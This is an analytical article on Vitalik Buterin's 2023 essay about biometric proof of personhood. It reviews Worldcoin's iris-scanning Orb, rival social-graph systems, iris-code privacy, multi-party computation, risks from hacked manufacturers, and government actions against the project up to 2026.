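# Vitalik Buterin's 2023 essay on biometric proof of personhood

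## The problem Buterin posed and the verdict he reached

Proof of personhood lets an online system admit each human being once and keep programs out, ideally without learning who anyone is. Developers on Ethereum, a public blockchain whose users hold accounts under cryptographic keys rather than names, have spent years trying to build it. On 24 July 2023 Ethereum's co-founder, Vitalik Buterin, published a long assessment of the attempts so far, *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?* (2023). Worldcoin, an identity project that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, launched its cryptocurrency token the same day. Worldcoin scans people's irises with a spherical device called the Orb, then gives them a credential called a World ID. It had 2 million users from its trial period and was taking its Orbs to 35 cities in 20 countries, according to the Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI's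 Sam Altman launches Worldcoin crypto project* (2023).

Buterin judged that every known method of proving personhood has a serious weakness, but that the weaknesses differ, so builders should combine iris scanning, face or behaviour checks on ordinary phones, and vouching among acquaintances. He neither endorsed nor dismissed Worldcoin. He also saw a risk in having no proof of personhood at all. Before publishing, he talked to the Worldcoin team and to the community around a rival system, Proof of Humanity, so his account of those two draws partly on the people who built them.

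### One person, ten thousand votes

Suppose an online community of 3,000 people votes on how to spend a common fund, with one vote per account. One member writes a script that opens 10,000 accounts. She can now outvote everyone else combined, and nobody can tell from the tally. This is a Sybil attack, in which one person or program poses as many participants to gain votes, money or influence.

The damage can be worse under voting rules chosen for their fairness. In quadratic voting, *v* votes on a question cost *v*² credits, so voters can express strong preferences, but each extra vote costs more than the last. A person with one account pays 10,000 credits for 100 votes, while someone with 100 accounts can cast one vote from each for a total of 100 credits. *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, a review of the field by Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues (2020), reported that Gitcoin, a platform that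 funds open-source software using a related formula, was planning to adopt two proof-of-personhood systems.

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), the computer scientist John Douceur showed that Sybil attacks are always possible without a logically centralized authority to certify identities, except under assumptions no real network meets. The problem is hard because Buterin wants protection from these attacks without such an authority. The systems he reviews all use evidence from outside the network, such as a person's body or circle of friends. Whether this lets Worldcoin escape Douceur's result is debatable, since a fleet of Orbs from one manufacturer looks much like a central authority.

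Buterin defines a proof-of-personhood system as one that creates a list of public keys and guarantees that a different human controls each one. (The owner of a public key signs messages with a matching secret key, called the private key, and anyone can check the signature using the public key.) A human can add only one key to the list, and a bot can add none. Ideally, the list does not reveal which human controls which key.

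In *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy*, Ford (2020) traced the term "proof of personhood" to a 2017 paper, six years before Buterin's essay. Ford also drew a distinction central to the field between identity, which concerns the attributes that tell one person from another, and personhood, which concerns the right of every real person to take part, whatever their attributes. A passport check establishes identity in order to establish personhood. Ford thought this was backwards and wanted systems that never require a name.

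### Why Buterin wants it, and where AI comes in

Buterin's case rests on the flaws in how websites already fend off fake accounts. Some charge for entry. If a fake account is worth five dollars to a spammer, the fee has to exceed five dollars, and poor but genuine users must pay it too. Others rely on government-backed identity, such as passports and credit cards. This works, but it entails a loss of privacy he calls large and perhaps unacceptable, and it gives no protection against governments, which can issue as many identity documents as they like. It also excludes people. Siddarth and colleagues cite an estimate that official ID is a problem for 1.1 billion people. Many platforms also use automated filters to detect likely bots, but outsiders cannot inspect the filters, so an operator can quietly shut out users it dislikes.

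His larger worry is that the rich will control decisions, since many blockchain projects let people vote in proportion to the tokens they own. Switching to one vote per account does not help if accounts are free, because a wealthy actor or a hostile government can then create as many as it needs. Only tying each vote to a person protects against both concentrated wealth and fake accounts. The same reasoning applies to smaller decisions, like upvotes on social media posts, and to the "flagship application" of several proof-of-personhood projects, a token given to every registered human in equal daily amounts as a kind of universal basic income (UBI).

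Worldcoin's founders based their case on AI instead. Buterin reports their view that AI will create great wealth but may also destroy very many jobs and make it almost impossible to tell humans from bots, so the world needs a strong proof-of-personhood system and a UBI. Their launch letter, *Introducing Worldcoin* (Blania and Altman, 2023), is more guarded. It offers a way of "distinguishing humans from AI online while preserving privacy" and, eventually, a possible path to an AI-funded UBI. Altman told Reuters that a world with UBI was "very far in the future".

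This rationale had become prominent only recently. Schwartz (2023), in *Sam Altman's A.I.-busting crypto token Worldcoin is live*, reported that Worldcoin's early years centred on the token, and that the project began presenting itself as an answer to generative AI after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The critic Molly White, in Citation Needed's *Worldcoin*, called the change a pivot. The timing does not make the argument wrong, and it has since attracted commercial interest. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reported that Zoom, DocuSign and Tinder were among the companies with new or expanded integrations in April 2026, as the spread of AI agents made firms want to know whether a human was behind an interaction. The project, by then renamed World, was still struggling to persuade ordinary users to sign up.

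Buterin repeats the AI rationale, but his own case doesn't depend on it. A script from the 1990s could have opened the ten thousand accounts in the example above, and his argument about captured votes would stand if chatbots had never been invented. AI matters to him mainly as a tool for attackers, who can use it to fake the photographs, videos or even physical likenesses that a biometric check examines. Doubting that bots will soon pass for people online therefore doesn't answer his argument. A more damaging objection is that too little of importance may ever be decided, or paid out, per person on the internet to justify building such a system.

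### Enrolling with Worldcoin in 2023

Tools for Humanity, the company that develops Worldcoin, was the only maker of Orbs when Buterin wrote. Enrolment went as follows.

1. The user installs an app, which generates a private key and the matching public key on the phone.
2. The user visits an Orb in person, looks into its camera and holds up a QR code from the app. The QR code contains the public key.
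3. The Orb checks, with its sensors and machine-learned classifiers, that it has a real human in front of it. A second check establishes that the iris matches nobody who has enrolled before.
4. If both checks succeed, the Orb signs a message approving the iris code, a string of bits computed from the scan (Buterin calls it an iris hash). The code goes into a database, in 2023 a central server that the team intended to replace with a decentralized one. The user now has a World ID.
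5. When an application later asks for proof that the user is a unique human, the user proves possession of a private key that matches some public key in the database, without showing which.

The last step needs a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that a statement is true which reveals nothing else. Worldcoin uses a compact kind called a ZK-SNARK. An ordinary signature would also prove membership, but it would identify a particular key. Anyone could then compile a record of everything done with that key, and a single mistake linking the key to a name would expose the whole record. With the zero-knowledge proof, the user shows that they hold the private key to one of the roughly two million entries on the list, and the application learns only that. To catch people who try to vote twice, the proof also includes a number computed from the user's secret and the particular vote. A second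 attempt produces the same number, which reveals nothing about the key.

The iris is not used after step 4. Biometric Update's *World ID changing the world or sci fi dystopia* describes the uniqueness check as the iris code's only purpose at the time. From then on, only possession of the key matters, and nothing in step 2 guarantees that the key in the QR code belongs to the person whose eye is at the camera.

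### Four other ways in

Buterin divides proof of personhood into two broad types. Biometric systems verify a physical or behavioural trait. Social-graph systems accept a newcomer as real and unique because verified people vouch for them. For example, if Alice, Bob, Charlie and David are verified and all say that Emily is a real person, she probably is. Most projects mix the two, as the four he compares with Worldcoin show.

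To join Proof of Humanity, an applicant posts a name, a photo and a video, pays a deposit, and needs at least one existing member to vouch for them. According to Kleros' *Proof of Humanity FAQ*, anyone then has 3.5 days to challenge the profile, and Kleros, an online court, settles the dispute. An applicant who turns out to be fake loses the deposit, and members who vouched for a duplicate lose their own registration.

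**BrightID** has newcomers join a video call, or "verification party", where participants verify one another. A stricter level gives users a point for each verified friend or relative and, according to BrightID's *Bitu Verification*, takes away five when one of those contacts marks them as suspicious. Replying to Buterin, BrightID's founder called the parties a stop-gap and said verification should ideally come from people the newcomer already knows.

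To join Idena, a newcomer needs an invitation from a validated member and must be online when the whole network takes a test. The test consists of puzzles that show the same pictures in two orders, only one of which tells a sensible story. Because everyone takes the test at the same time and under a time limit, one person can hardly take it twice.

In **Circles**, existing users declare that they trust a newcomer. Circles' *How do I verify my account?* says the original app required three such users. Each user then issues a personal currency, which moves along these links of trust. Circles keeps no global list, so users can judge a stranger only from their own place in the network, and the system is not designed to meet Buterin's definition in full.

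### The comparison

Near the end of the essay, Buterin rates the approaches against one another. He divides biometric systems into general-hardware systems, which need only an ordinary phone or computer, and specialized-hardware systems, which need a purpose-built device such as the Orb.

| | Social graph | General-hardware biometric | Specialized-hardware biometric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection of privacy | Low | Fairly low | Fairly high |
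| Accessibility and scalability | Fairly low | High | Medium |
| Strength of decentralization | Fairly high | Fairly high | Fairly low |
| Security: keeping out fake people | High (if done well) | Low | Medium |

No approach is best on every criterion. Verifying people with an Orb instead of a phone improves privacy and security but worsens access and decentralization. Relying on a circle of acquaintances instead of a phone improves only security, and Buterin qualifies even that with "if done well". He describes himself as a cypherpunk, someone who looks to cryptography to protect individuals from powerful institutions, and admits that the Orb forces cypherpunks to trade "one deeply-held cypherpunk value against another".

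The ratings are Buterin's own judgements, and he gives no measurements for them. He also does not say how to weight the rows, so a reader who cares most about privacy and one who cares most about decentralization could draw opposite conclusions from the same chart.

The middle column in practice describes Proof of Humanity. Early in the essay, Buterin also counts Idena's puzzles among the biometric methods, but the column's ratings of "fairly low" privacy and "high" accessibility don't fit Idena. It asks for no face, name or voice, and Siddarth and colleagues considered it the only fully decentralized and privacy-preserving system of the seven they reviewed. It is also hard to call highly accessible, because users need an invitation and have to attend ceremonies, which were held about every two weeks in 2020.

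The chart also leaves out Ford's preferred method, the pseudonym party. People gather in a closed space at a set time, and each leaves with one anonymous token that is valid until the next gathering. The method relies on the fact that a person can be in only one place at a time. Ford considered linked events of this kind the only plausible way to make proof of personhood inclusive, equal, secure and private at once. Buterin writes of "at least" three approaches, which leaves room for a fourth, but he never rates pseudonym parties.

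The bottom row, security against fake people, is also narrow compared with Ford's four goals. It concerns enrolments with no real person behind them. Ford also asks for protection against bribery and coercion, where a real person votes as somebody else directs. Buterin discusses those dangers at length but doesn't give them a row of their own.

Buterin concludes from the chart that there is "no ideal form of proof of personhood" and that the three approaches should be treated as complementary, with more reliance on biometrics at first and on social graphs later. He expected a workable formula to take years, and he urged the community to press every team for open code and outside audits. The next day, in *Worldcoin's eye-scanning orb seems scary as hell*, Roberts (2023) fairly summarized the essay as finding a worthy attempt with real risks, but added his own view that the company deserved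 "the benefit of the doubt". Buterin had wanted the community to exercise "a lot of vigilance" over all the teams, including Worldcoin's.

The next three sections test the table's rows against the replies and the later evidence: privacy first, then accessibility together with decentralization, then security.

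## Privacy: what an iris registry reveals and what one ID per person costs

Vitalik Buterin rated the privacy of iris scanning "fairly high", the best privacy rating in his table, and he reached this rating by treating two leaks separately. The first is that a proof-of-personhood system could link everything a person does online to their real name. Buterin called this leak "arguably unacceptably large" but easy to fix with zero-knowledge proofs. The second comes from the registry itself, because Worldcoin must keep data computed from every member's eyes to turn away people who have already enrolled. Proofs made later on a phone don't change what that data reveals.

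The rival systems reveal more through their lists of members than Worldcoin, which needed only a string of bits for each person. Proof of Humanity has to publish a video of every member so that anyone who wants to challenge a fake can watch it. BrightID newcomers appear on a video call with many other users, and Circles makes public who trusts whom.

### How two iris codes match

An ordinary cryptographic hash would be useless for this job. Changing one bit of its input scrambles the whole output, and two photographs of the same eye never agree exactly. The Orb instead runs image filters over the picture and records the results as bits, so that similar pictures give similar codes. To compare two codes, the system counts the positions where they differ. Here is a toy version with 20 bits:

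| Scan | Code | Bits that differ from the first scan |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's eye at enrolment | 1011 0010 1110 0101 0011 | – |
| Ann's eye a month later | 1001 0010 1010 0101 1011 | 3 |
| Ben's eye | 1110 1001 1100 1001 0110 | 10 |

Scans of different eyes differ in about half their bits, as two series of coin tosses would. If the system treats six or fewer differences as a match, it recognizes Ann and accepts Ben as a new person. With a lower limit, Ann might get a second ID after a poor scan, while a higher limit would make the system start rejecting new people whose scans resemble those of someone already registered.

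A 20-bit code would be far too short in practice. If every bit were a coin toss, about 6% of pairs of different eyes would differ in six bits or fewer, so a newcomer checked against two million people would match more than 100,000 of them. Worldcoin's codes had 12,800 bits, according to *Large-Scale MPC* (Bloemen, Gillespie and colleagues, 2024). Each code comes with a mask that marks bits made unusable by things like eyelashes, and the system calculates what share of the bits usable in both scans differ. It also tries 31 slightly rotated versions of each new code, for both eyes, making 62 comparisons per enrolled person.

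### What the stored codes gave away, and to whom

Buterin conceded that the iris codes leak information in two ways. Someone who scans a person's iris, by force or in secret, can compute the code and check it against the database to learn whether that person has enrolled. He saw no way to prevent this, since the system uses the same check to catch repeat enrolments. The codes might also reveal sex, ethnicity and perhaps medical conditions. He thought this second leak was far smaller than what other mass data collection, such as street cameras, already captures, and concluded that "the privacy of storing iris hashes seems sufficient". He cited no test of what the codes reveal, so his view of the second leak is an educated guess.

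Buterin's account of who could search the database doesn't match how Worldcoin worked in 2023. He wrote of a "public registry of biometric scans", but elsewhere in the essay he correctly said the iris codes were stored on a central server, which Tools for Humanity ran. Only the public half of each user's credential went onto the blockchain, so a stranger with a stolen iris scan had nothing to check it against. The company could check a scan against the stored codes, and so could a thief who broke into the server or a government that compelled the company to help.

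The public registry was still only a plan. According to an earlier Worldcoin white paper, which WorldDAO has republished, iris codes would have to be public for anyone to be able to run the uniqueness check. Buterin's concession about strangers therefore applies to a system that Worldcoin might have built.

The company held more data than Buterin's account suggests. Its server kept each iris code together with the matching public credential, and users could add a phone number or email address. Zero-knowledge proofs hid what each user did afterwards, but imperfectly, because someone who watched when credentials appeared and when proofs followed might guess which belonged together. Worldcoin also stored full iris scans for users who accepted its invitation to let it keep them, although Buterin wrote that the system did not store them. Molly White argued in Citation Needed that this choice was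 less free than it looked. Orbs were scarce and the matching algorithm was still changing, so a user who refused could lose their verified status unless they could reach an Orb for a new scan. Worldcoin later withdrew the option, which it announced in *Understanding Personal Custody and its benefits* (2024).

White's main objection was that a code unique to each person is sensitive data, whatever Worldcoin calls it, and that nobody can reset an iris like a password. The comparison is only partly apt, because a thief could not use an iris code to get into an account or spend money, but could use it for the rest of the owner's life to recognize the same eye in other scans. White cited Buterin on the possibility that codes reveal sex, ethnicity or illness, but left out his conclusion that the leak was small.

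She also attacked answering every privacy question with "zero-knowledge proofs", a habit that Harry Halpin, co-founder of the privacy project Nym, calls "zero-knowledge washing". The proofs help only if applications use them well and users keep their private keys secret. She quoted Worldcoin's own warning that a user who loses control of a key can be linked even to past actions. That point has held up better than her worry about the codes, and Buterin based much of his 2025 argument on it.

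### Publishing less: error-correction data

Buterin suggested two stronger designs for anyone who found stored codes too revealing. The simpler one replaces each code with published error-correction data, a set of parity bits that each record whether some group of bits in the original code contains an odd or even number of ones. When the person returns, the system uses the parity bits to find which bits of the new scan have flipped and repair the code exactly. It can then compare an ordinary hash of the repaired code with a stored hash.

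Buterin claimed that if two scans of one eye reliably differed in under 10% of their bits, the system could publish at least five times fewer bits. The arithmetic doesn't support this. The published bits have to distinguish every pattern of flips that might have occurred. A 20-bit code with at most two flips has 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 possible patterns, and telling 211 cases apart takes eight bits. The saving is from 20 bits to 8 at best. For long codes with randomly placed errors, the fraction needed approaches the binary entropy

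*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the share of flipped bits. *H*(0.1) is about 0.47, so a 12,800-bit code would need about 6,000 published bits, or roughly half. A fivefold saving would require scans of the same eye to differ in only about 3% of bits.

A fivefold reduction would lower the amount the registry might reveal about sex, ethnicity or health to someone without a scan, but it would not fix the first leak. Someone with a fresh scan of a person's iris could still run the same repair and find out whether that person had enrolled. Inversed Tech's *Biometric security at any scale* lists error-correcting codes among the methods the firm evaluated for World, but World chose Buterin's other suggestion.

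### Splitting the codes among several parties

That suggestion was to keep the database inside a multi-party computation (MPC), in which several parties compute on data that none of them can read alone. Only Orbs could query the database, at a limited rate. Buterin warned that this would make the protocol much more complex and that somebody would have to govern the set of parties.

The system that Bloemen and colleagues designed for Worldcoin starts by splitting each code into secret shares. Suppose one number in the code is 7. The Orb picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*. It sends the first party the height of the line at *x* = 1, which is 10, and sends 13 and 16 to the other two. A party with one point learns nothing about the 7, because lines through that point can start at any height. Two parties together can draw the line and read off the secret. (The real system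 uses arithmetic that wraps around, like a clock's, so the size of a share gives no hint either.)

The parties can match codes without reassembling them. The Orb writes one kind of bit as +1, the other as −1, and any bit that the mask excludes as 0. Multiplying two codes position by position then gives +1 where they agree and −1 where they differ. Adding the products gives 17 − 3 = 14 for Ann's two scans above and 10 − 10 = 0 for Ann and Ben. With a limit of six differences, a match needs a total of at least 8. Each party multiplies and adds its own shares to get a share of the total. The parties then jointly test whether the total reaches the minimum, and they can combine the results for the whole database into a single answer of match or no match.

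Speed had been the obstacle. Janus, an earlier system for preventing duplicate claims on humanitarian aid, managed about 400 comparisons a second with its faster cryptographic method. Bloemen and colleagues achieved more than 690,000 on one processor core, comparing codes six times as long. With three parties each using eight Nvidia H100 chips, they reached 4.29 billion a second, enough to check 32 newcomers against 4.2 million stored codes in just under two seconds. Worldcoin wanted to check ten people a second against tens of millions of codes. The work grows in proportion to the registry, so Worldcoin would need more machines as the registry expanded.

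The privacy guarantee assumes that most of the parties are honest, because any two of the three could pool their shares and rebuild every code. It also assumes that the parties follow the protocol, although the design can be adapted to detect cheating. Two of the paper's five authors worked for the Worldcoin Foundation, including Remco Bloemen. At Devcon, the Ethereum developers' conference, Bloemen (2024) later used Buterin's essay in *Exploring Proof of Personhood* to argue that private identity systems need Ethereum, combined with zero-knowledge proofs and MPC.

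Worldcoin had begun to split its codes before that paper's three-party version was ready. In May 2024 the Worldcoin Foundation announced that secret sharing had let it permanently delete the iris codes from its old system. The first version had two nodes and the second had three, according to Least Authority's *World* (2024), an outside security audit. In 2025 World launched a further version, called anonymized multi-party computation (AMPC). AMPC also hides the masks, which earlier nodes could read, and returns only a yes or no. Crowdfund Insider's *World ID Privacy and Performance Now Enhanced with AMPC* (2025) gives its capacity as 50 million "pairwise uniqueness comparisons" a second. If each of those checks one person against another and involves 62 code comparisons, the figure is close to the three-party paper's.

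According to Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships*, four institutions ran AMPC at its launch: the blockchain engineering company Nethermind, the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg in Germany, the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. Neither Tools for Humanity nor the World Foundation ran a node. By March 2026 the technology was checking irises for a network of nearly 18 million users, according to The Next Web's *Austrian startup TACEO launches a network that runs sensitive computation* (2026).

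This protects irises better than the company server of 2023 did, since a thief who breaks into one node gets only random-looking numbers. It also goes well beyond what Buterin considered sufficient. But World overstates the protection when it tells users on its privacy page that it "doesn't store your biometrics". The shares still encode everyone's irises, and they stay private only as long as too few operators collude. When an Orb submits someone's iris, the result also still reveals whether that person has enrolled, which is the leak Buterin thought unavoidable.

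### When everyone has exactly one ID

A system could fix both leaks and still reduce people's privacy. Many people keep one account under their own name and others that nobody connects to them. If every website demands a proof of unique personhood, those other accounts may disappear.

Near the end of the 2023 essay, Buterin suggested two ways to address this problem. Applications could let each person open up to five profiles, or they could charge for extra ones on a quadratic scale, "N accounts for a cost of $N²". One account would then cost $1, ten would cost $100, and ten thousand would cost $100 million, so an activist could afford a few pseudonyms without attackers being able to afford accounts in very large numbers. He doubted that applications would do this unprompted, so he proposed building the option into the protocol. He also took seriously the pessimists who wanted to obstruct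 every identity system because they expected powerful institutions to misuse any of them. He rejected their conclusion because it would leave online votes open to capture by the rich.

Buterin strengthened the pessimists' case in *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?* (2025), written after discussions with members of the World team. He assumed that the cryptography works perfectly and examined what could still go wrong. The user's phone holds a secret number, *s*, and the public registry holds its hash, H(*s*). When the user joins a forum, the phone computes an identifier from the secret and the forum's name, H(*s*, forum), much like the number that exposes a double vote. A shop would receive H(*s*, shop), and the two sites can't tell from these identifiers that they share a user.

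World ID could already separate a user's actions within one application as well, but Buterin expected most applications not to use this feature. A social network would accept one identifier per user and allow one account, whereas an ordinary person today can easily get about five Google accounts. The new system could therefore leave people with less practical pseudonymity than they have now, even though each site learns less about them.

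The shared secret *s* is also a single point of failure, because anyone who obtains it can recompute the person's identifier for every site and see everything they have done there. A government could demand it, and Buterin noted that the United States had begun requiring visa applicants to make their social media accounts public. An employer could require it as a condition of a job. The zero-knowledge proof would then no longer protect the person's privacy, but the limit of one account per person would remain. Buterin argued that a fixed allowance of five identities would not help much, since anyone who knows the allowance can demand all five.

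### The case for several kinds of ID

Buterin responded by questioning whether applications need exactly one ID per person. A universal basic income needs a free first identity and some limit that makes collecting many identities unprofitable. Voting needs protection against concentrated power, and he offered a rough derivation of the quadratic price for this case. Someone with ten times the resources can buy ten times the votes and gains ten times as much from each vote that goes their way, so they have a hundred times the incentive to influence the result. If *N* identities bring *N*² power, they should cost *N*².

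Charging more for each additional identity is difficult because the system has to track how many a buyer already has. If each person registered one secret, the system could compute each identifier from that secret and a counter, and raise the price as the counter rises. But then a single secret again unlocks every account. Without a secret common to all of a person's identities, the system can't distinguish ten purchases by one person from first purchases by ten people.

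Buterin accepted that the ideal is hard to build and proposed approximating it with "pluralistic identity", in which no single issuer dominates. People could vouch for one another, as in Circles, or websites could accept many kinds of ID, such as passports, World IDs and Google accounts. Most people have some of these but not all, and each additional one takes more effort to get. A person with damaged eyes may still have a passport, and a stateless person may have some other proof. Someone who demands that a person disclose their identities can't know how many to ask for. The approach fails if one type of ID approaches 100% market share, because websites can then require that ID alone. Buterin called this the biggest risk of identity systems that try too hard to be universal.

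Buterin's argument about coercion is strong. His claim that the effort of collecting IDs rises faster than quadratically is weaker, because it is an estimate, not a measurement, and an organized buyer might get passports or old Google accounts far more cheaply than an ordinary user. A site that accepts five types of ID also gives five votes to anyone who holds all five. That may be tolerable for upvotes on a forum, but less so for dividing a common fund.

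Biometric Update's report on the 2025 essay included no reply from World, but the project's later engineering addresses part of the criticism. World ID 4.0, released in April 2026, gives a service a single-use identifier for each verification, according to Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations*. In World's developer documentation, the phone produces these identifiers with the help of separate nodes, which hold their own key. Buterin had suggested something similar in 2025, with the application as the second party, so that a user's secret alone would no longer be enough to reconstruct their history. The protection again depends on who runs the nodes. IPTF, an Ethereum privacy group, warns that such systems need independent operators, because a coalition of operators could otherwise recover the underlying identifier.

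None of this prevents a social network from limiting each person to one account. World defines the identifier by user, application and action, so the platform can make "open an account" the action. World's statements about market share differ. Its code repository presents World ID as a complement to existing identity systems, which fits Buterin's case for having several of them. But at a privacy conference in April 2025, Altman and his co-founder Alex Blania argued that everyone should enrol because the network would work best that way, according to Biometric Update's *World puzzled by lack of public trust in massive technology corporations*.

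Buterin changed his mind about the rule of one ID per person. In 2023 he included it in his definition of proof of personhood, and he attributed the threat to pseudonymity mainly to institutions that might misuse it. By 2025 he thought the rule itself caused most of the remaining risk, whether it was enforced with irises or passports. He wanted everyone to be able to get several IDs at a quadratic price, so that each one cost more than the last, although in 2023 he had considered it a weakness of social graphs that well-connected people could collect several. The quadratic price and his hope that a large biometric network could provide the first members of a social graph both predated 2025.

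## Access and control: Orbs compared with social graphs

Getting a World ID requires visiting an Orb, and few people lived near one when Worldcoin launched. Buterin contrasted "only a few hundred Orbs" with billions of smartphones. Molly White of Citation Needed counted 346 Orbs, or one for every 23 million people, and gHacks' *Your guide to all Worldcoin orb locations* (2023) put the number of locations at 119, across 18 countries. Buterin thought that even if several firms made many more Orbs, it would be hard to put one within five kilometres of everyone. Covering a country the size of France that densely would take more than 8,000 evenly spaced devices.

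Users need a phone as well as access to an Orb. White noted that about a third of the world had no smartphone, and that birth defects, surgery or disease leave some people without an iris the Orb can scan. Buterin therefore rated phone-only systems best on access. He ranked social graphs below the Orb because a newcomer who knows no member can hardly join.

Buterin cited Aadhaar, India's national ID system, as evidence that biometrics can reach a whole population. He argued that India had no other way to enrol so many people quickly without massive fraud from duplicate and fake accounts, but admitted that Aadhaar protects privacy far less than the systems he was reviewing. The example is good evidence that the technology works at scale, but a state can make people enrol in ways that a start-up can't. White cited reports that HIV patients in India had to give their supposedly optional Aadhaar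 numbers to get antiretroviral drugs. Aadhaar's size is therefore weak evidence of how far a voluntary network can spread.

### Reach in 2026

By April 2026 about 17.9 million people had enrolled with World, roughly 1.1 million of them in North America, according to Axios. The total was nine times what it had been at launch. Enrolment since launch had averaged one person every five or six seconds, a little faster than the one every eight seconds Altman reported in 2023. At that pace, World would need about 170 more years to reach its goal of a billion people. Gil (2026) wrote in *Layoffs Reportedly Hit Sam Altman's Creepy Eyeball-Scanning Startup* that part of the problem is that people have to travel to be scanned.

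The number of Orbs has grown more slowly than the number of users. According to Biometric Update's *World wants big retail partners to house more of its Orbs*, World had 1,300 in place in October 2025, roughly the 1,500 it had planned in 2023. It intended to have 7,500 in the United States alone by May 2026. In February 2026, Trevor Traina, chief business officer of Tools for Humanity, told TIME that the company had been "Orb-constrained" and was looking at other ways to prove that someone is real.

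World's country figures are easy to misread. SecurityBrief US repeats World's claim of verified humans in 160 countries, but in October 2025 World said its technology was available in "20+" countries. A year later it opened its World ID app to downloads in more than 150 countries, but users still have to visit an Orb to get proof that they are human (EconoTimes, *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*, 2026).

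Some Orbs are now going into offices. World offers to install one at an employer's premises so that any employee can enrol, according to a sales deck quoted in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026). *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Nusca, 2026) reports that financial firms plan to keep Orbs for this purpose. This helps people who work at investment firms, but they are probably not the people Buterin had in mind when he cited smartphone ownership in sub-Saharan Africa. An employee may also find it harder to refuse a scan than a passer-by in a shopping mall.

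### Three routes to central control

Buterin identified three ways a biometric system could fall under central control. One is governance, because someone must make the final decision when participants disagree about who is real. A system like Circles, which has no global list, might avoid this, but only if it pays no rewards in outside money. Paying in dollars, for example, would require someone to decide who qualifies.

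A proprietary algorithm could also quietly exclude people, as a platform's bot filter can. Publishing the code solves this only if outsiders can confirm that the machines run it. Proof of Humanity avoids the problem because its members judge one another's videos.

The Orb adds a hardware risk that Buterin considered much greater for Worldcoin than for its rivals. Users can't tell whether an Orb contains a backdoor, and a manufacturer with a backdoor could create as many fake identities as it liked, even if the surrounding software were perfect. Worldcoin planned to let other companies make Orbs under the supervision of a DAO, an organization whose members vote through a blockchain. Buterin thought this plan could fail if one manufacturer came to dominate, which would centralize control again, or if many shared the market, since a single dishonest or hacked one could then flood the system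 with fakes.

### One hacked manufacturer

Suppose ten manufacturers have each enrolled a million people, and hackers use one manufacturer to add a million fake IDs. The fakes then make up 9% of the 11 million IDs. If every ID is used to vote, the hackers can overturn any result in which the genuine voters split more closely than 55 to 45. If only two million genuine users vote, the fakes account for a third of the votes.

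Worldcoin proposed to guard against bad Orbs with regular audits, in which inspectors would check that Orbs matched their specifications and had not been tampered with. Buterin compared this to international nuclear inspections, and hoped that even a very imperfect version would greatly reduce the number of bad Orbs. But inspectors who picked a tenth of all Orbs at random each month would still take ten months on average to reach a particular bad one. White objected that a network meant for billions of people would need audits on an enormous scale.

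To guard against bad Orbs that auditors miss, Buterin wanted each ID to be traceable to the manufacturer that issued it, and ideally to the individual Orb. The record could stay on the holder's phone, as long as the holder could prove it on demand. In the example, the community could then cancel every ID the hacked manufacturer had approved, which would remove all the fakes but also the IDs of the million honest people who had used its Orbs.

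Tracing IDs to individual Orbs could reduce this loss. If the manufacturer had 500 Orbs with 2,000 honest users each, and all the fakes came from five of them, only 10,000 honest people would have to enrol again. But hackers who controlled the whole company could spread the fakes evenly, 2,000 per Orb. Half the IDs from every Orb would then be fake, so knowing which Orb issued an ID would no longer help.

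White pointed out that cancelling IDs doesn't recover tokens already paid out. New users received 25 Worldcoin tokens, worth about $59 at the time, so a million fakes could have claimed nearly $59 million on paper. She thought the project could only stop a bad Orb from creating more IDs. Buterin's plan would also disable existing fakes, but it would protect only later votes and payments.

### What World has opened since 2023

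When Buterin wrote his essay, Tools for Humanity had already published most of the Orb's source code. The licence prohibited uses such as mass surveillance and would become fully open only after four years. In October 2024, World presented a new Orb with a removable memory card holding its operating instructions and said it wanted truly decentralized manufacturing, according to Biometric Update. Blockworks reported that World was setting up production in Texas by the time of its American launch in 2025, though a new factory doesn't by itself mean that an independent company makes the Orb.

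World also released an open-source toolkit for zero-knowledge proofs. *World releases open-source toolkit for privacy-preserving identity proofs* (McConvey, 2026) describes it as designed mainly for phones. The toolkit covers what people prove with their credentials, so it doesn't help anyone check how an Orb accepts or rejects people.

World's executives describe its openness differently. In *How to save the internet*, Birchall (2026) reports Traina as saying that the company had made much of its infrastructure open source, while product chief Tiago Sada told Fortune in October that "everything is open source and auditable" (Nusca). Even if Sada is right, published code can't prove that the Orb in a particular shop runs it. Traina also said that World still "has to become" a decentralized protocol. Independent institutions now hold the shares of the iris codes, but Buterin's rating of "fairly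 low" for decentralization still fits the way people enrol.

### What governments did

Buterin warned that governments could ban Orbs to keep their citizens out of the network, or force people to scan their eyes and then take over their accounts. The Institute for National Strategic Studies, part of the US National Defense University, has since raised a similar concern about whoever controls where Orbs go.

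Kenya was the first country to ban the project. Tens of thousands of people queued there over three days at the launch, according to The Conversation, and the government banned the project later in 2023, according to the investment firm CoinShares. Torpey lists several later actions against the project, and an opinion column in Splice Today gives the grounds for Indonesia's.

| Authority and date | Action | Stated ground |
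|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, May 2024 | Ordered the project to stop scanning | Collection of face and iris images was "unnecessary and excessive" |
| Indonesia, May 2025 | Suspended the local operation | Licensing breaches |
| Kenya's High Court, May 2025 | Ordered the deletion of biometric data collected in Kenya | Token payments had induced people to consent |
| Philippines, October 2025 | Issued a cease-and-desist order | Token payments were an "undue influence", so consent was invalid |

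The authorities objected to how the project collected data, obtained consent or registered its business, rather than to citizens joining an independent identity network. But a halt still has the effect Buterin feared, because residents can't enrol or replace a lost ID without going abroad. Enforcement was also easy. Hong Kong sent inspectors to six sites and shut the operation down, according to Splice Today. A regulator would find it much harder to stop people vouching for one another on their phones.

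The decisions in Kenya and the Philippines also undermine part of Buterin's case for a free token. He valued the token because it gives people an easily understood reason to learn about the system and hold on to their own IDs. Both authorities concluded that this incentive had invalidated people's consent. Deletion orders create another problem, because once a system has erased someone's iris code, it can't recognize them if they enrol again.

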